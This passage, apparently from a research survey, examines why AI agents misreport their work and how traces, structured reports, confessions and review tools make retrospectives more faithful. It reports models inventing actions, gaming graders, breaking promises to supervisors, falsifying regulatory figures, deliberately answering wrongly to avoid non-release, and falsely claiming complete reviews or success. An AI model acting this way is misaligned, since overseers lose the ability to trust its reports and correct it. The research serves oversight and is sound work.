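Results from OverclaimBench suggest that agents don't make false claims because they lose track of a long record. The benchmark's files all fitted in the models' context windows, and those in its security audit filled less than 4% of the smallest one. Smyth and colleagues also found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If losing track were the cause, agents with little to remember should have made fewer false claims.

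An agent may still have memory problems when its history fits in the context window. *Slipstream* (2026) notes that models become less accurate as their context grows, even when it still contains all the relevant information. That might explain why an agent miscounts a few files out of 240, but it doesn't explain well why an agent that opened one proof reported reading all of them.

### Rewards for looking successful

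In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, which reported an early case of a model inventing its own actions. The version of OpenAI's o3 they tested had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users challenged such claims, it often defended them with more invented details.

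OpenAI later offered an explanation based on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), models may learn to trick graders that make mistakes, because attempts that look successful earn a high reward. OpenAI adds that models may also pick up some deception from their initial training text. The laptop claim fits that second explanation at least as well, since people who say they ran some code have often used a laptop.

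A grader that sees only the final answer could reward false reports even if it judges answers well. Halstead and Westover consider a user who asks a model to reach an answer by a particular method. The grader cannot tell whether the model took a shortcut, so a model that did should score better by claiming to have followed the method than by admitting the shortcut. This holds only if the shortcut gives the same answer as the method would have. When they added a comment to a factoring task revealing that the number was prime, o3-mini misdescribed its reasoning more often, as this explanation predicts.

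*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence that beliefs about a grader affect honesty. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI used an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training. They further trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete its task.

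| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying figures in a report to regulators.

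So a model's honesty can depend on what it thinks the grader wants, and in this case that dependence grew during training. But the evidence comes from a single training run, and the released o3 had safety training that these versions lacked. Breaking a promise also differs from misdescribing finished work, although the falsified report comes close to the latter.

If rewards cause false reports, changing the rewards should reduce them. For GPT-5, OpenAI created impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 answered deceptively 17% of the time on coding tasks with an obstacle, compared with 47% for o3. When the browsing tools were broken, the rates were 11% for GPT-5 and 61% for o3. These results fit the explanation, but GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

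Smyth and colleagues point out that the later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. One possible reason is that GPT-5's training rewarded it for admitting that a task was impossible, which differs from admitting that it skipped part of a possible one. The agents in OverclaimBench could have opened every file, so an honest report would have had to reveal that they chose not to.

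Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could have produced the false claims:

- **Gaming the reward.** The grader did not check whether the work had happened, so convincing reports of unfinished work scored well and models learned to write them.
- **Learning the wrong goal.** The training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported. Training therefore never separated doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appeared only when the work became tedious.

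Under the first reading, the training data should contain false reports that earned high scores, while under the second it should contain few or none. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training caused the overclaiming. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same long tasks, with a grader that checks the trace for only one copy.

Rewards may also affect the summaries that agents write for themselves. *RECAP* (2026) notes that a reward for the whole task supervises those summaries only indirectly, through the task's success. An unfaithful summary could therefore earn a high reward if the run ends well. Chu cites an OpenAI report on summaries from reinforcement learning that contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data without saying so. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. An agent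 that resumes work from such a summary could give a false account just by following its own notes.

### Guessing at reasons

A trace records which tool an agent called, but not the computation inside the model that led to the call. Without some access to that computation, an agent can only guess why it skipped the tests.

People have a similar problem. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The researchers argued that people often explain their choices using common beliefs about what causes such choices. Outside observers, who share those beliefs, tend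 to give the same explanations.

Models can also misreport how they do arithmetic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described the way most people explain addition, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

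The reasoning a model writes before it answers can also leave out what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, slipped hints into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In the o3 study, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but actions aimed at pleasing the grader in 39% to 42%. At least 7% of transcripts therefore contained such an action without reasoning about the grader.

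Models can sometimes detect their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey artificially activated a concept inside a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. These studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. But introspection would have to be much more reliable than this before investigators could accept an agent's explanation as evidence in a postmortem.

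Agents differ from people in what they know about their own actions. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people generally know what they did and what they paid attention to, even when they do not know why. An agent's only memory of its actions is the text in its context, and that text may be missing. Transluce noted that o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so it had nothing to consult when a user asked how it had reached a previous answer. However, a complete trace lets others check an agent's account of its actions line by line, and researchers can rerun a model with a suspected influence removed, which they cannot do with a person.

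Weak introspection therefore explains unreliable accounts of motives, such as the "panic" in the Replit case, but not false claims about which files an agent opened, since the agent can check those if the tool calls are still in its context. It may also help explain why reports drift towards abandoned plans, because a plan, like a common-sense theory, provides a plausible version of events.

Models can also recognise more of their errors than they normally disclose. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model trained to report when it had broken instructions or taken a shortcut. In five tests of made-up facts reported in *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the model made something up and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and made something up without admitting it in 2.9%. It therefore admitted about 93% of its fabrications, but in 11% of cases it confessed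 to fabrications that had not happened. These tests concerned facts about the world, so they do not show that a model would recognise a false report of its own actions equally well. Confessions also miss any error that the model does not know it made.

### Would another model be a better witness?

Models can be biased towards text they wrote. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 score summaries of news articles. The models scored their own summaries higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the stronger this preference was. But judging the quality of a news summary is different from checking a report against a trace, and these models are now old.

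The same bias could affect OverclaimBench, because its judge was a Claude model and so were three of the twelve models it assessed. The results for those three show no clear pattern of favouritism, but a judge model from another company could check the same reports.

A model from another company can still miss a lot. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in agents' reports, using the conversation and tool records behind them. Most sessions in SWE-chat came from Claude Code, so the checker was usually reading another company's agent. It found 59.71% of the unfaithful claims, and about a fifth of the claims it flagged were faithful. With more detailed guidance, it found 86.98%. The study cannot show whether a separate model does better than the original agents, because Yang and colleagues did not have those agents check their own reports.

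A separate narrator has a clear advantage because it can start from the full trace instead of the agent's summary. It is probably not much worse at explaining the agent's motives, since the agent is often guessing too. But it may skip parts of a long trace, as the agents in OverclaimBench skipped files, and its own training may favour a report that sounds complete. It can also adopt the viewpoint of the agent it is reading about, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Hugging Face investigation.

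Researchers could test for the cause directly by giving the same full trace to a fresh copy of the model that produced it and to an unrelated model, then comparing both accounts with the original agent's. If the fresh copy made fewer errors than the original agent, the agent's extra errors likely came from lost context or from the earlier conversation. If the unrelated model made fewer errors than the fresh copy, and the two were equally good at reading other models' traces, that would suggest the model is lenient towards its own work.

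## Which methods make a retrospective more faithful?

The largest measured gain comes from settling the facts in a structured form before a model writes any prose. Asking a model to be honest helps less. In one test, this mostly led the model to add a caveat to an answer that was still wrong. Better review tools help people find errors faster, but there is little evidence that they help people find more errors. All these methods compare an account with its record, so none can correct a false record.

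### Checking a single claim

Suppose the online shop's checkout page fails again, the log has five entries, and the agent writes in its account, "The restart fixed the errors."

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 09:12 | Measurement: 9% of checkout requests fail |
| 09:18 | Health check: checkout is responding |
| 09:20 | Agent restarts checkout |
| 09:22 | Payment provider reports that its outage is over |
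| 09:26 | Measurement: 0.3% of checkout requests fail |

A checker can test the claim in five steps:

1. Find the restart. The log has it at 09:20, so the agent did restart checkout.
2. Find measurements of the errors. The 09:12 and 09:26 entries give the share of failed requests. The health check shows only that the program was running.
3. Compare the times. Only the 09:26 measurement came after the restart, so only that one can show its effect.
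4. Compare the values. Failures fell from 9% to 0.3%, so the errors had nearly stopped.
5. Look for a test of the cause. The agent could have restarted half of the shop's servers and compared them with the rest, but the log has no such test. The checker marks the causal claim as untested.

A corrected account would read, "The agent restarted checkout at 09:20, and by 09:26 failures had fallen from 9% to 0.3%. Nobody tested whether the restart caused the drop." When the failure is in an agent system, reruns like DoVer's can test the cause.

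Even the corrected account leaves out the 09:22 entry, because nothing in the original sentence would lead a checker to it.

### Linking claims to evidence

Most of the steps in a trace have no bearing on the final answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by agents that used websites to answer questions or complete tasks. The runs averaged 12 steps, but only about three were needed to check the result. A tool that finds those steps could save a reviewer a lot of reading.

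*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes such a tool for coding and data-analysis sessions. Ordinary code copies the session's messages, tool calls and results into records that point back to the original transcript. A model then groups related records into units of work, and those units into phases such as inspecting, executing and validating. It also adds links with fixed meanings. For example, "produces" connects a command to the file it created, "checked_by" connects a change to the test that checked it, and "supports" connects evidence to a claim. A reviewer starts from a claim and follows the links back to the records.

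The "checked_by" link is the most useful for claims about fixes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each outcome claim to the action that verified it and marking claims that have none. In the checkout example, the restart would link to the 09:26 measurement. The claim "All tests pass" would have no link if the agent had never run the tests.

In one of LEDGER's two case studies, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library, and its tests passed. The agent then checked how the library's other functions handled missing points on the route, added a safeguard and ran another test. The final message reported one passing run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

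These were demonstrations, so nobody knows whether LEDGER helps reviewers catch more errors. The records are reliable copies, but a model chooses the links, and Kim and colleagues warn that its choices can be incomplete or wrong. A mistaken "supports" link could mislead a reviewer who doesn't open the record.

HANSEL picks out the web pages that an answer relied on and restores them as the agent saw them, including its search terms and filters, so a reviewer can notice, for example, that the agent looked for apartments in the wrong place. It found 86.3% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence, and 80.2% of the pages it selected were among those marked. In a study with 14 people, participants worked faster and with less effort, but that comparison covered only the tasks they completed correctly, so it does not show that they caught more of the agent's mistakes.

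Links also make an account easier to correct. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes storing each claim, its evidence and the result of any check as separate items. If new evidence contradicts a claim, the system adds a new result and a corrected claim but keeps the old ones. Readers of a postmortem could then see what its writers believed at the time and when they changed their minds.

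### Recording sources during writing

A model can also name its source as it writes each sentence, so that nobody has to find the evidence afterwards. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a small open-weight model to do this when answering questions about images. With each sentence, the model records which tool call it relied on, which part of the result it used, and whether the sentence quotes, condenses or infers from that result. A checker then gives three yes-or-no verdicts, scored as 1 or 0:

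Valid source = (the tool call exists) × (the cited evidence is genuine) × (the evidence supports the sentence)

During reinforcement learning, even a correct answer receives zero reward if any of its sources is invalid, such as an invented citation.

| Measure, on 2,550 test questions | Trained on examples only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 73.6% | 78.2% |
| Traceability accuracy | 77.5% | 93.6% |
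| Match with reference sources (F1) | 70.7% | 90.5% |

Traceability is easier to achieve than correctness. If the first two rows are both shares of answers, at least 15% of the final model's answers were traceable but wrong.

A language model did part of the checking, and it may be biased. The answers averaged only 2.4 sentences, so the method has not been tested on anything as long as an incident report. Yu and colleagues also point out that a valid source does not prove that the model used it, because the model could guess the answer first and then find a passage that fits. To filter such cases out of their training data, they removed the cited evidence and discarded examples in which neither the answer nor its sources changed.

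Causal claims are especially hard to check this way. A writer could claim that "the restart fixed the errors", cite the real 09:26 measurement, and label the claim an inference. A strict checker would reject it because the measurement does not show the cause, but a lenient one could easily accept it.

### Settling the facts before writing

In constrained narration, a model puts an existing set of facts into words and may not add anything to them. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, build those facts in a structured report:

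1. Put the trace into a standard format that separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.
2. Have a model divide the user's goal into separate requirements.
3. For each step, have a model judge whether the agent is treating each requirement as met, and whether the trace contains evidence for it. Each positive judgement must point to a specific place in the trace.
4. Use ordinary code to discard judgements with invalid pointers and label any mismatch between the agent's behaviour and the evidence.
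5. Have a model describe the resulting report, using only what is in it.

Suppose the shop's agent had to bring failures below 1%, and it closed the incident right after the restart. Closing the incident implies that the agent considered the requirement met. If no measurement followed the restart, the code would apply the label "ungrounded", and the written account should mention the missing evidence. Another label covers the opposite case, where the evidence was available but the agent did not act on it.

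To test the reports, a person built reference versions directly from 32 traces of agents answering questions. The structured reports matched an average of 81.6% of the reference entries. When the same model filled in the same form in a single pass, it matched 6.1%. An entry with any wrong detail counted as an error.

People also judged whether the written accounts were faithful to the traces. The counts below come from the published percentages.

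| How the model wrote the account | Accounts | Judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| From a report built in steps and checked by code | 32 | 0 |
| From a report the model filled in at once | 31 | 4 |
| Directly from the trace | 26 | 12 |

The middle row suggests that the gap between 81.6% and 6.1% overstates the benefit to readers. Even reports with very low strict scores usually led to accounts that people considered at least partly faithful. Much of the improvement may come from having the model work from any structured form. The stepwise method was still rated more faithful than the one-step version. DeepFaith, which also prepared the evidence before writing, reduced invented events.

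The human evaluation used only 12 questions. The method did worse on traces from an outside collection, where it matched 64.4% of the reference entries, perhaps partly because those traces rarely showed the agent's calls to external tools. Vineis and colleagues stress that their method can explain only what the trace recorded.

Their results also show that automatic scoring can be too lenient. On the same 23 accounts written directly from traces, a model judge rated 83% positively overall, while people rated 22% positively. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found the same leniency in their model judge.

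### Asking for admissions

A simpler approach is to ask the model to be honest. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) tested this on 100 invented logs. In each log, a first query returned data on a narrow topic, but a broader query never returned. The user then asked a question that only the broader query could answer, so a faithful report would say that the answer was not available yet.

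| Addition to the prompt | Left out the gap | Mentioned it but used the old data | Reported that it could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 25 | 2 |
| "Be honest in your response." | 9 | 83 | 8 |
| A form with a section for unresolved items | 70 | 26 | 4 |

The honesty instruction made GPT-5.6 Sol much more likely to mention the gap, but the model usually still answered with the old data. The last column is uncertain because Rocchia checked 15 such verdicts from the model judge by hand and agreed with only 11.

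The form did not help. In 70 of the 100 logs, the model wrote on the form that nothing remained unresolved while the query was still pending. The form mentioned the pending query in the same 30 logs where the accompanying prose did. An "open questions" heading in a postmortem template could fail in the same way, because the model may repeat the view it has taken in the rest of the document.

A direct question worked much better. In a preliminary check, Rocchia asked the same model whether any tool call had left data missing, and it answered yes for all 110 logs. Data was missing from all of them, so the check does not show how often the question would raise a false alarm. Still, the model could evidently detect the missing data but did not treat it as something to report.

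### Training models to confess

OpenAI's confessions method trains a model to report on its own answer and rewards the report separately. After the model has answered, a system message prompts it to list every instruction the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and note any uncertainties. During training, a second model scores this report only for honesty. The score does not affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and receive more for admitting that it cheated.

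Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that this works because telling the truth is usually easier than lying convincingly. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, cheating is more likely to be rewarded. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how, while a denial might fail to convince the grader. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to trick the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate and eventually admitted nearly every violation.

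On average across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. The share of violations it failed to confess is higher. If a model broke instructions in 20% of its answers, this false-negative rate would mean that it failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of the misses to confusion, for example over an ambiguous instruction.

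In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made the model more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective when it had misbehaved, instead of saying it was unsure, as it often had before. Confessions seemed to get worse in one test, where the model gave wrong answers on purpose because a high score would have stopped its release. Most of these cases were borderline, since the model admitted giving wrong answers but not why.

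A confession covers a fixed set of questions, so it may miss a problem nobody thought to ask about. It also comes after the work is finished, so it reports bad behaviour without preventing it. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and did not test whether confessions improve incident reports.

The models that break rules most often seem the least reliable at voluntarily admitting it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports of agents that had broken a rule. The six models with the most violations disclosed them in 1 to 9 of their 19 or 20 reviewed runs, while each of the other six disclosed them in most of its runs. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied.

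### What human reviewers catch

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a review interface for an agent that browses the web. The interface lists the task's requirements, marks each one as met, unknown or contradicted, and shows the assumptions the agent made. Each item links to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and an ordinary trace with screenshots for the other four.

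| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but they made only two more correct judgements. Their confidence rose most when they had accepted a wrong answer. The study was too small to rule out a real improvement in accuracy, and the size of the rise in confidence is also uncertain. The result is still worrying because reviewers who feel sure of a wrong answer have little reason to check it again.

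The green check marks may be part of the cause. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's trace and marked a requirement as met whenever the trace indicated it was, even if the agent had not met it.

A sensible-looking process can also mislead reviewers. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the two designs. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A well-written retrospective could easily have the same effect, since it presents the work as an orderly series of steps.

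Outside such studies, reviewers probably read less. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use a coding agent. The engineers paid close attention to the plan, but less once the agent began producing code and long messages. They mostly checked whether the resulting spreadsheet looked right. Afterwards, none could correctly say how many functions the program had, and only two understood what the first function did.

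Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers also supervise agents before and during the work, for instance by setting limits or planning with them. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the oversight described in the interviews consists of spot checks and rules of thumb, not full review. These studies do not report how much of a trace developers read, but a process that relies on someone reading all of it is unlikely to work.

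### Omissions and false records

Every method that starts from a claim can miss what the account leaves out. In the checkout example, all five steps miss the payment provider's recovery at 09:22, which could explain the drop in failures just as well as the restart could. A checker would find it by starting from the log instead and asking which entries could change a reader's conclusion. For a claim about a fix, the checker would list everything that changed between the last bad measurement and the first good one.

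*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence, distinguishes omitted evidence from missing citations, irrelevant sources, and unsupported or contradicted claims. Model judges seem poor at detecting omissions. In the study by Vineis and colleagues, the model judge flagged nine of the 25 accounts that people had marked as lacking essential information.

Basing a retrospective on the log does not help if the log is false. In one study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent ordering food recorded that it had added three items to the cart, but the cart held only two. A participant believed the record but could have caught the error by opening the cart.

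The checkout example has the same weakness. If the 09:26 measurement came from a faulty monitor, or if the agent had written the entry itself, the claim would still pass the first four steps. The payment provider's own count of completed payments could expose the error.

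## How do errors in retrospectives affect what an organisation learns?

People and agents use retrospectives to decide what to change, so an error in one can do harm long after the incident. Researchers have measured this harm in agents that store lessons from their own runs, and some of those agents performed worse than agents with no stored lessons. The same harm is plausible in companies that learn from AI-written postmortems, but it is mostly unmeasured.

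### From a wrong cause to a repeated failure

A postmortem changes practice through the work that follows it. At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, the team responsible for an incident analyses the cause and starts on preventive actions, and neighbouring teams join the review. *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?* (Kolesnikov, 2025) reports that the incident stays open until engineering leaders agree that those actions have progressed enough. The postmortem then goes into an archive of thousands.

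The ticket-booking site's payments stopped when its database became read-only. If the cause was a full disk but an AI-written draft blamed the order service, the team might rewrite how that service retries failed requests. If a routine clean-up job then freed some disk space overnight and payments resumed, the rewrite would seem to have worked.

At the end of the year, the company counts its outages by cause. It counts this one as a software bug, so managers pay for more software testing and nobody sets up an alert for full disks. When the disk fills up again, the engineer on duty finds the old postmortem and starts by investigating the order service.

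Evidence supports parts of this chain. Models often name the wrong cause in tests, and causes that stay in place do tend to produce more failures. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023), which covers a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service, reports that failures with similar or identical causes often recur within a short period. But that doesn't show how many of the repeats followed a wrong diagnosis. A good reviewer can also break the chain, in this case by asking why payments resumed before the new code went live.

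### Two years of postmortems at Zalando

The misleading statistic is the step where AI could do the most damage, because a model can read far more postmortems than a person can. Zalando used models to find out why its datastores (databases, caches and file storage) kept being involved in outages. A careful reader needs 15 to 20 minutes for one postmortem. Google's NotebookLM cut that to about five minutes, but its summaries contained severe hallucinations, so the company built its own pipeline:

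1. A model summarises each postmortem under five headings (the issue, its causes, its impact, the resolution and the preventive actions) and notes anything unclear or missing.
2. A model names the datastores that directly contributed to the incident, or answers "None".
3. For each datastore, a model describes its role in the incident in three to five sentences, which Zalando calls a digest.
4. A model reads all the digests about one datastore and writes a page on the patterns they share.
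5. The company compares the patterns with the original postmortems to decide where to invest.

Early versions used small models, which hallucinated in up to 40% of cases when summarising and analysing incidents. One falsely reported an outage of DynamoDB, an Amazon database, because the name appeared in the title of a linked document. Stricter prompts and human feedback brought the rate below 15%, and Kolesnikov says it has been negligible since the switch to a larger model.

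Kolesnikov uses the term "surface attribution error" for blaming a technology because a postmortem mentions it prominently, even though it did not cause the incident. The error still occurs about 10% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4, despite instructions and examples meant to prevent it. Avoiding it requires distinguishing technologies that caused an incident from those that were only affected by it. In one incident, an update to a software library had made every attempt to write to DynamoDB fail, and a digest that Zalando published correctly described DynamoDB as affected but working normally.

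How much a 10% error distorts the statistics depends on what the 10% is a share of, which Kolesnikov does not specify. Suppose 400 postmortems mention a file-storage service that contributed to only 20 of the incidents. If the model wrongly blames the service in 10% of the other 380, it adds 38 false cases to the 20 real ones, so the service did not contribute to about two-thirds of the incidents blamed on it. If instead 10% of the blamed cases are wrong, the count is only slightly too high. In either case, technologies that many systems use will be falsely blamed more often, because they come up in more postmortems.

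During development, staff compared every digest with its original postmortem and voted it up or down. Later they checked a random 10% to 20% of the summaries in each batch. People still edit the final report. Random checks give a good estimate of the error rate, but most individual errors reach the next stage unnoticed. The checks also compare the model's text with the postmortem rather than the incident, so they would not catch a wrong cause in the postmortem.

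The pipeline never became reliable at extracting numbers such as financial losses, customers affected or repair times, so Zalando takes those from a separate internal dataset. The pipeline's analysis of incidents involving Zalando's own technologies was also unacceptable, according to Kolesnikov because the models' knowledge is mainly of public technologies.

Kolesnikov reports that the pipeline cut the time for an analysis from days to hours. It also linked repeated failures involving Amazon's S3 file storage to configuration mistakes. Zalando responded with automatic checks of configuration changes, which Kolesnikov credits with preventing 25% of later datastore incidents. He doesn't explain how the company arrived at that figure, and other changes over the same period could have contributed. The main findings, such as untested changes and too little spare capacity, are broad enough that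 a few misattributed incidents wouldn't change them, but a decision to replace one particular database would be much more sensitive to such errors.

### Lessons that agents store for themselves

Some agents learn from retrospectives without a person in between. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a method called Reflexion has an agent write a short postmortem after each failure and puts that text into its prompt for the next attempt. The survey warns, for example, that if an agent wrongly concludes that a certain request always fails, it will stop making that request and never see the evidence that would correct the belief.

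Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) found in *Is this machine playing?* that an agent did better on a later task after they removed a false belief from its notes. They had left 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 in a simulated world for 30 hours each, with text files for their notes. One agent had recorded as fact that a rock could not be placed, and discovered only by chance that it could.

Removing false lessons does not always make an agent succeed, however. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined 16 household tasks on which agents kept writing nearly the same reflection after each failure. None of the 121 reflections named the right object. One agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. When the researchers wiped the memory before each attempt, the agents solved two of the tasks on the first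 try, which had previously taken seven and eight attempts. They still failed the other 14, apparently because those tasks were too hard for them. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model. A later model, GPT-4o mini, always named the right object but also solved only two of the tasks.

#### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

Newer models can still get worse at a task when they rewrite their lessons many times. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 started with 19 puzzles that it could solve without stored lessons. Each puzzle requires finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised those lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved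 all 19.

The researchers repeated the experiment ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without lessons, 55.1% after one round and 38.5% after ten. The 58.5% may be too high because the researchers chose puzzles that the model could solve without lessons, but the drop from the first round to the tenth doesn't depend on that figure.

They also let four newer models manage their own notes over 400 steps.

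| Model | Accuracy without stored lessons | Highest accuracy with lessons | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Picking the highest point of a fluctuating series exaggerates the decline that follows. It is fairer to compare the results with those from using no lessons. By that comparison, two models ended up worse off, one was unchanged and Claude Sonnet 5 still benefited. Rewriting can make a lesson worse by removing the conditions under which it applies, as when "Restart the service if its memory is full" becomes "restart the service".

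Keeping the original records seems safer than relying on lessons drawn from them. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared several kinds of memory across three open-weight models and three sets of tasks. On average, agents succeeded 49.0% of the time with stored lessons and 53.5% with the raw records of earlier runs. A basic agent that stored nothing averaged about 41%, so the lessons helped, but less than the records they came from.

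The best design, at 59.9%, kept the records, wrote new guidance for a task when needed and discarded it afterwards. In four direct comparisons, storing the guidance instead lowered success by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a bad lesson may not be enough, because an agent that followed it will have left records of mistaken actions, and a model that later reads those records may write the same lesson again.

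The order of the tasks also affects whether stored lessons help. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, retested a lesson-storing method called ReasoningBank on web-browsing tasks. It raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points in the usual order, which starts with easy tasks, but lowered it by 4.5 points when they shuffled the tasks. Many of the lessons sounded sensible but could not be applied, such as advice to use a website's programming interface when the agent only had a browser. Real incidents do not arrive in order of difficulty, so the shuffled result is probably the better guide.

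#### Lessons from bad luck

An accurate account of a failure can still lead to a bad lesson if the failure was bad luck. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in *Lessons from Luck* with 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, each of which offered a choice of two tools. A log of past runs showed that one tool worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, the log and the result of the failed run, and chose a tool for the next run.

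The models picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Of the 11 models, Qwen 3.8 Max picked the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect.

Some of these choices may not have been mistakes. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in the half of the logs that included a statement that failures were independent. It was 18.1 points in the other half, where a recent failure could be reasonable evidence that the tool had broken.

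The rate fell to 7.5% when Nakayashiki changed the instructions for writing the lesson and told the models to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand. It fell to 3.1% with an instruction that was the same after successes and failures and let the model say that nothing needed to change. Postmortem templates could also include that option, since people will usually supply a corrective action if the form requires one.

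#### Lessons that go out of date

A correct lesson can also become wrong later. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task with a tool and then changed the tool without announcing it. In one case, they renamed a calendar's participant field from "attendees" to "guests". The tool's description included the new name, but the agent used the old one. The calendar accepted the request and saved the event without participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the meeting.

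When the documentation left out what the tool's values meant, agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. When the documentation was complete, agents with outdated experience failed in 348 runs and reported success in 347 of them. An agent that then wrote a lesson from its own false report would record the outdated method as one that had just worked.

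Announcing the change barely helped. Having the agent check the result after each action did work, although it more than doubled the number of model calls. The services were small simulations, so the percentages do not apply directly to a company's systems. But companies change their software constantly, and an old postmortem can go out of date in the same way.

### Controls on reusing old conclusions

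Diviner, a system Meta built to investigate failures in its recommendation and ranking systems, treats past incidents as suggestions. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diviner* that incident reports are "not ready-to-use memory". A postmortem combines what engineers saw during the incident with what they worked out later. For example, it might record that the ticket-booking database became read-only at 14:02, although nobody knew that until the next morning. A model that reads the whole document sees the cause alongside the symptoms, and may expect the same cause when similar symptoms appear again.

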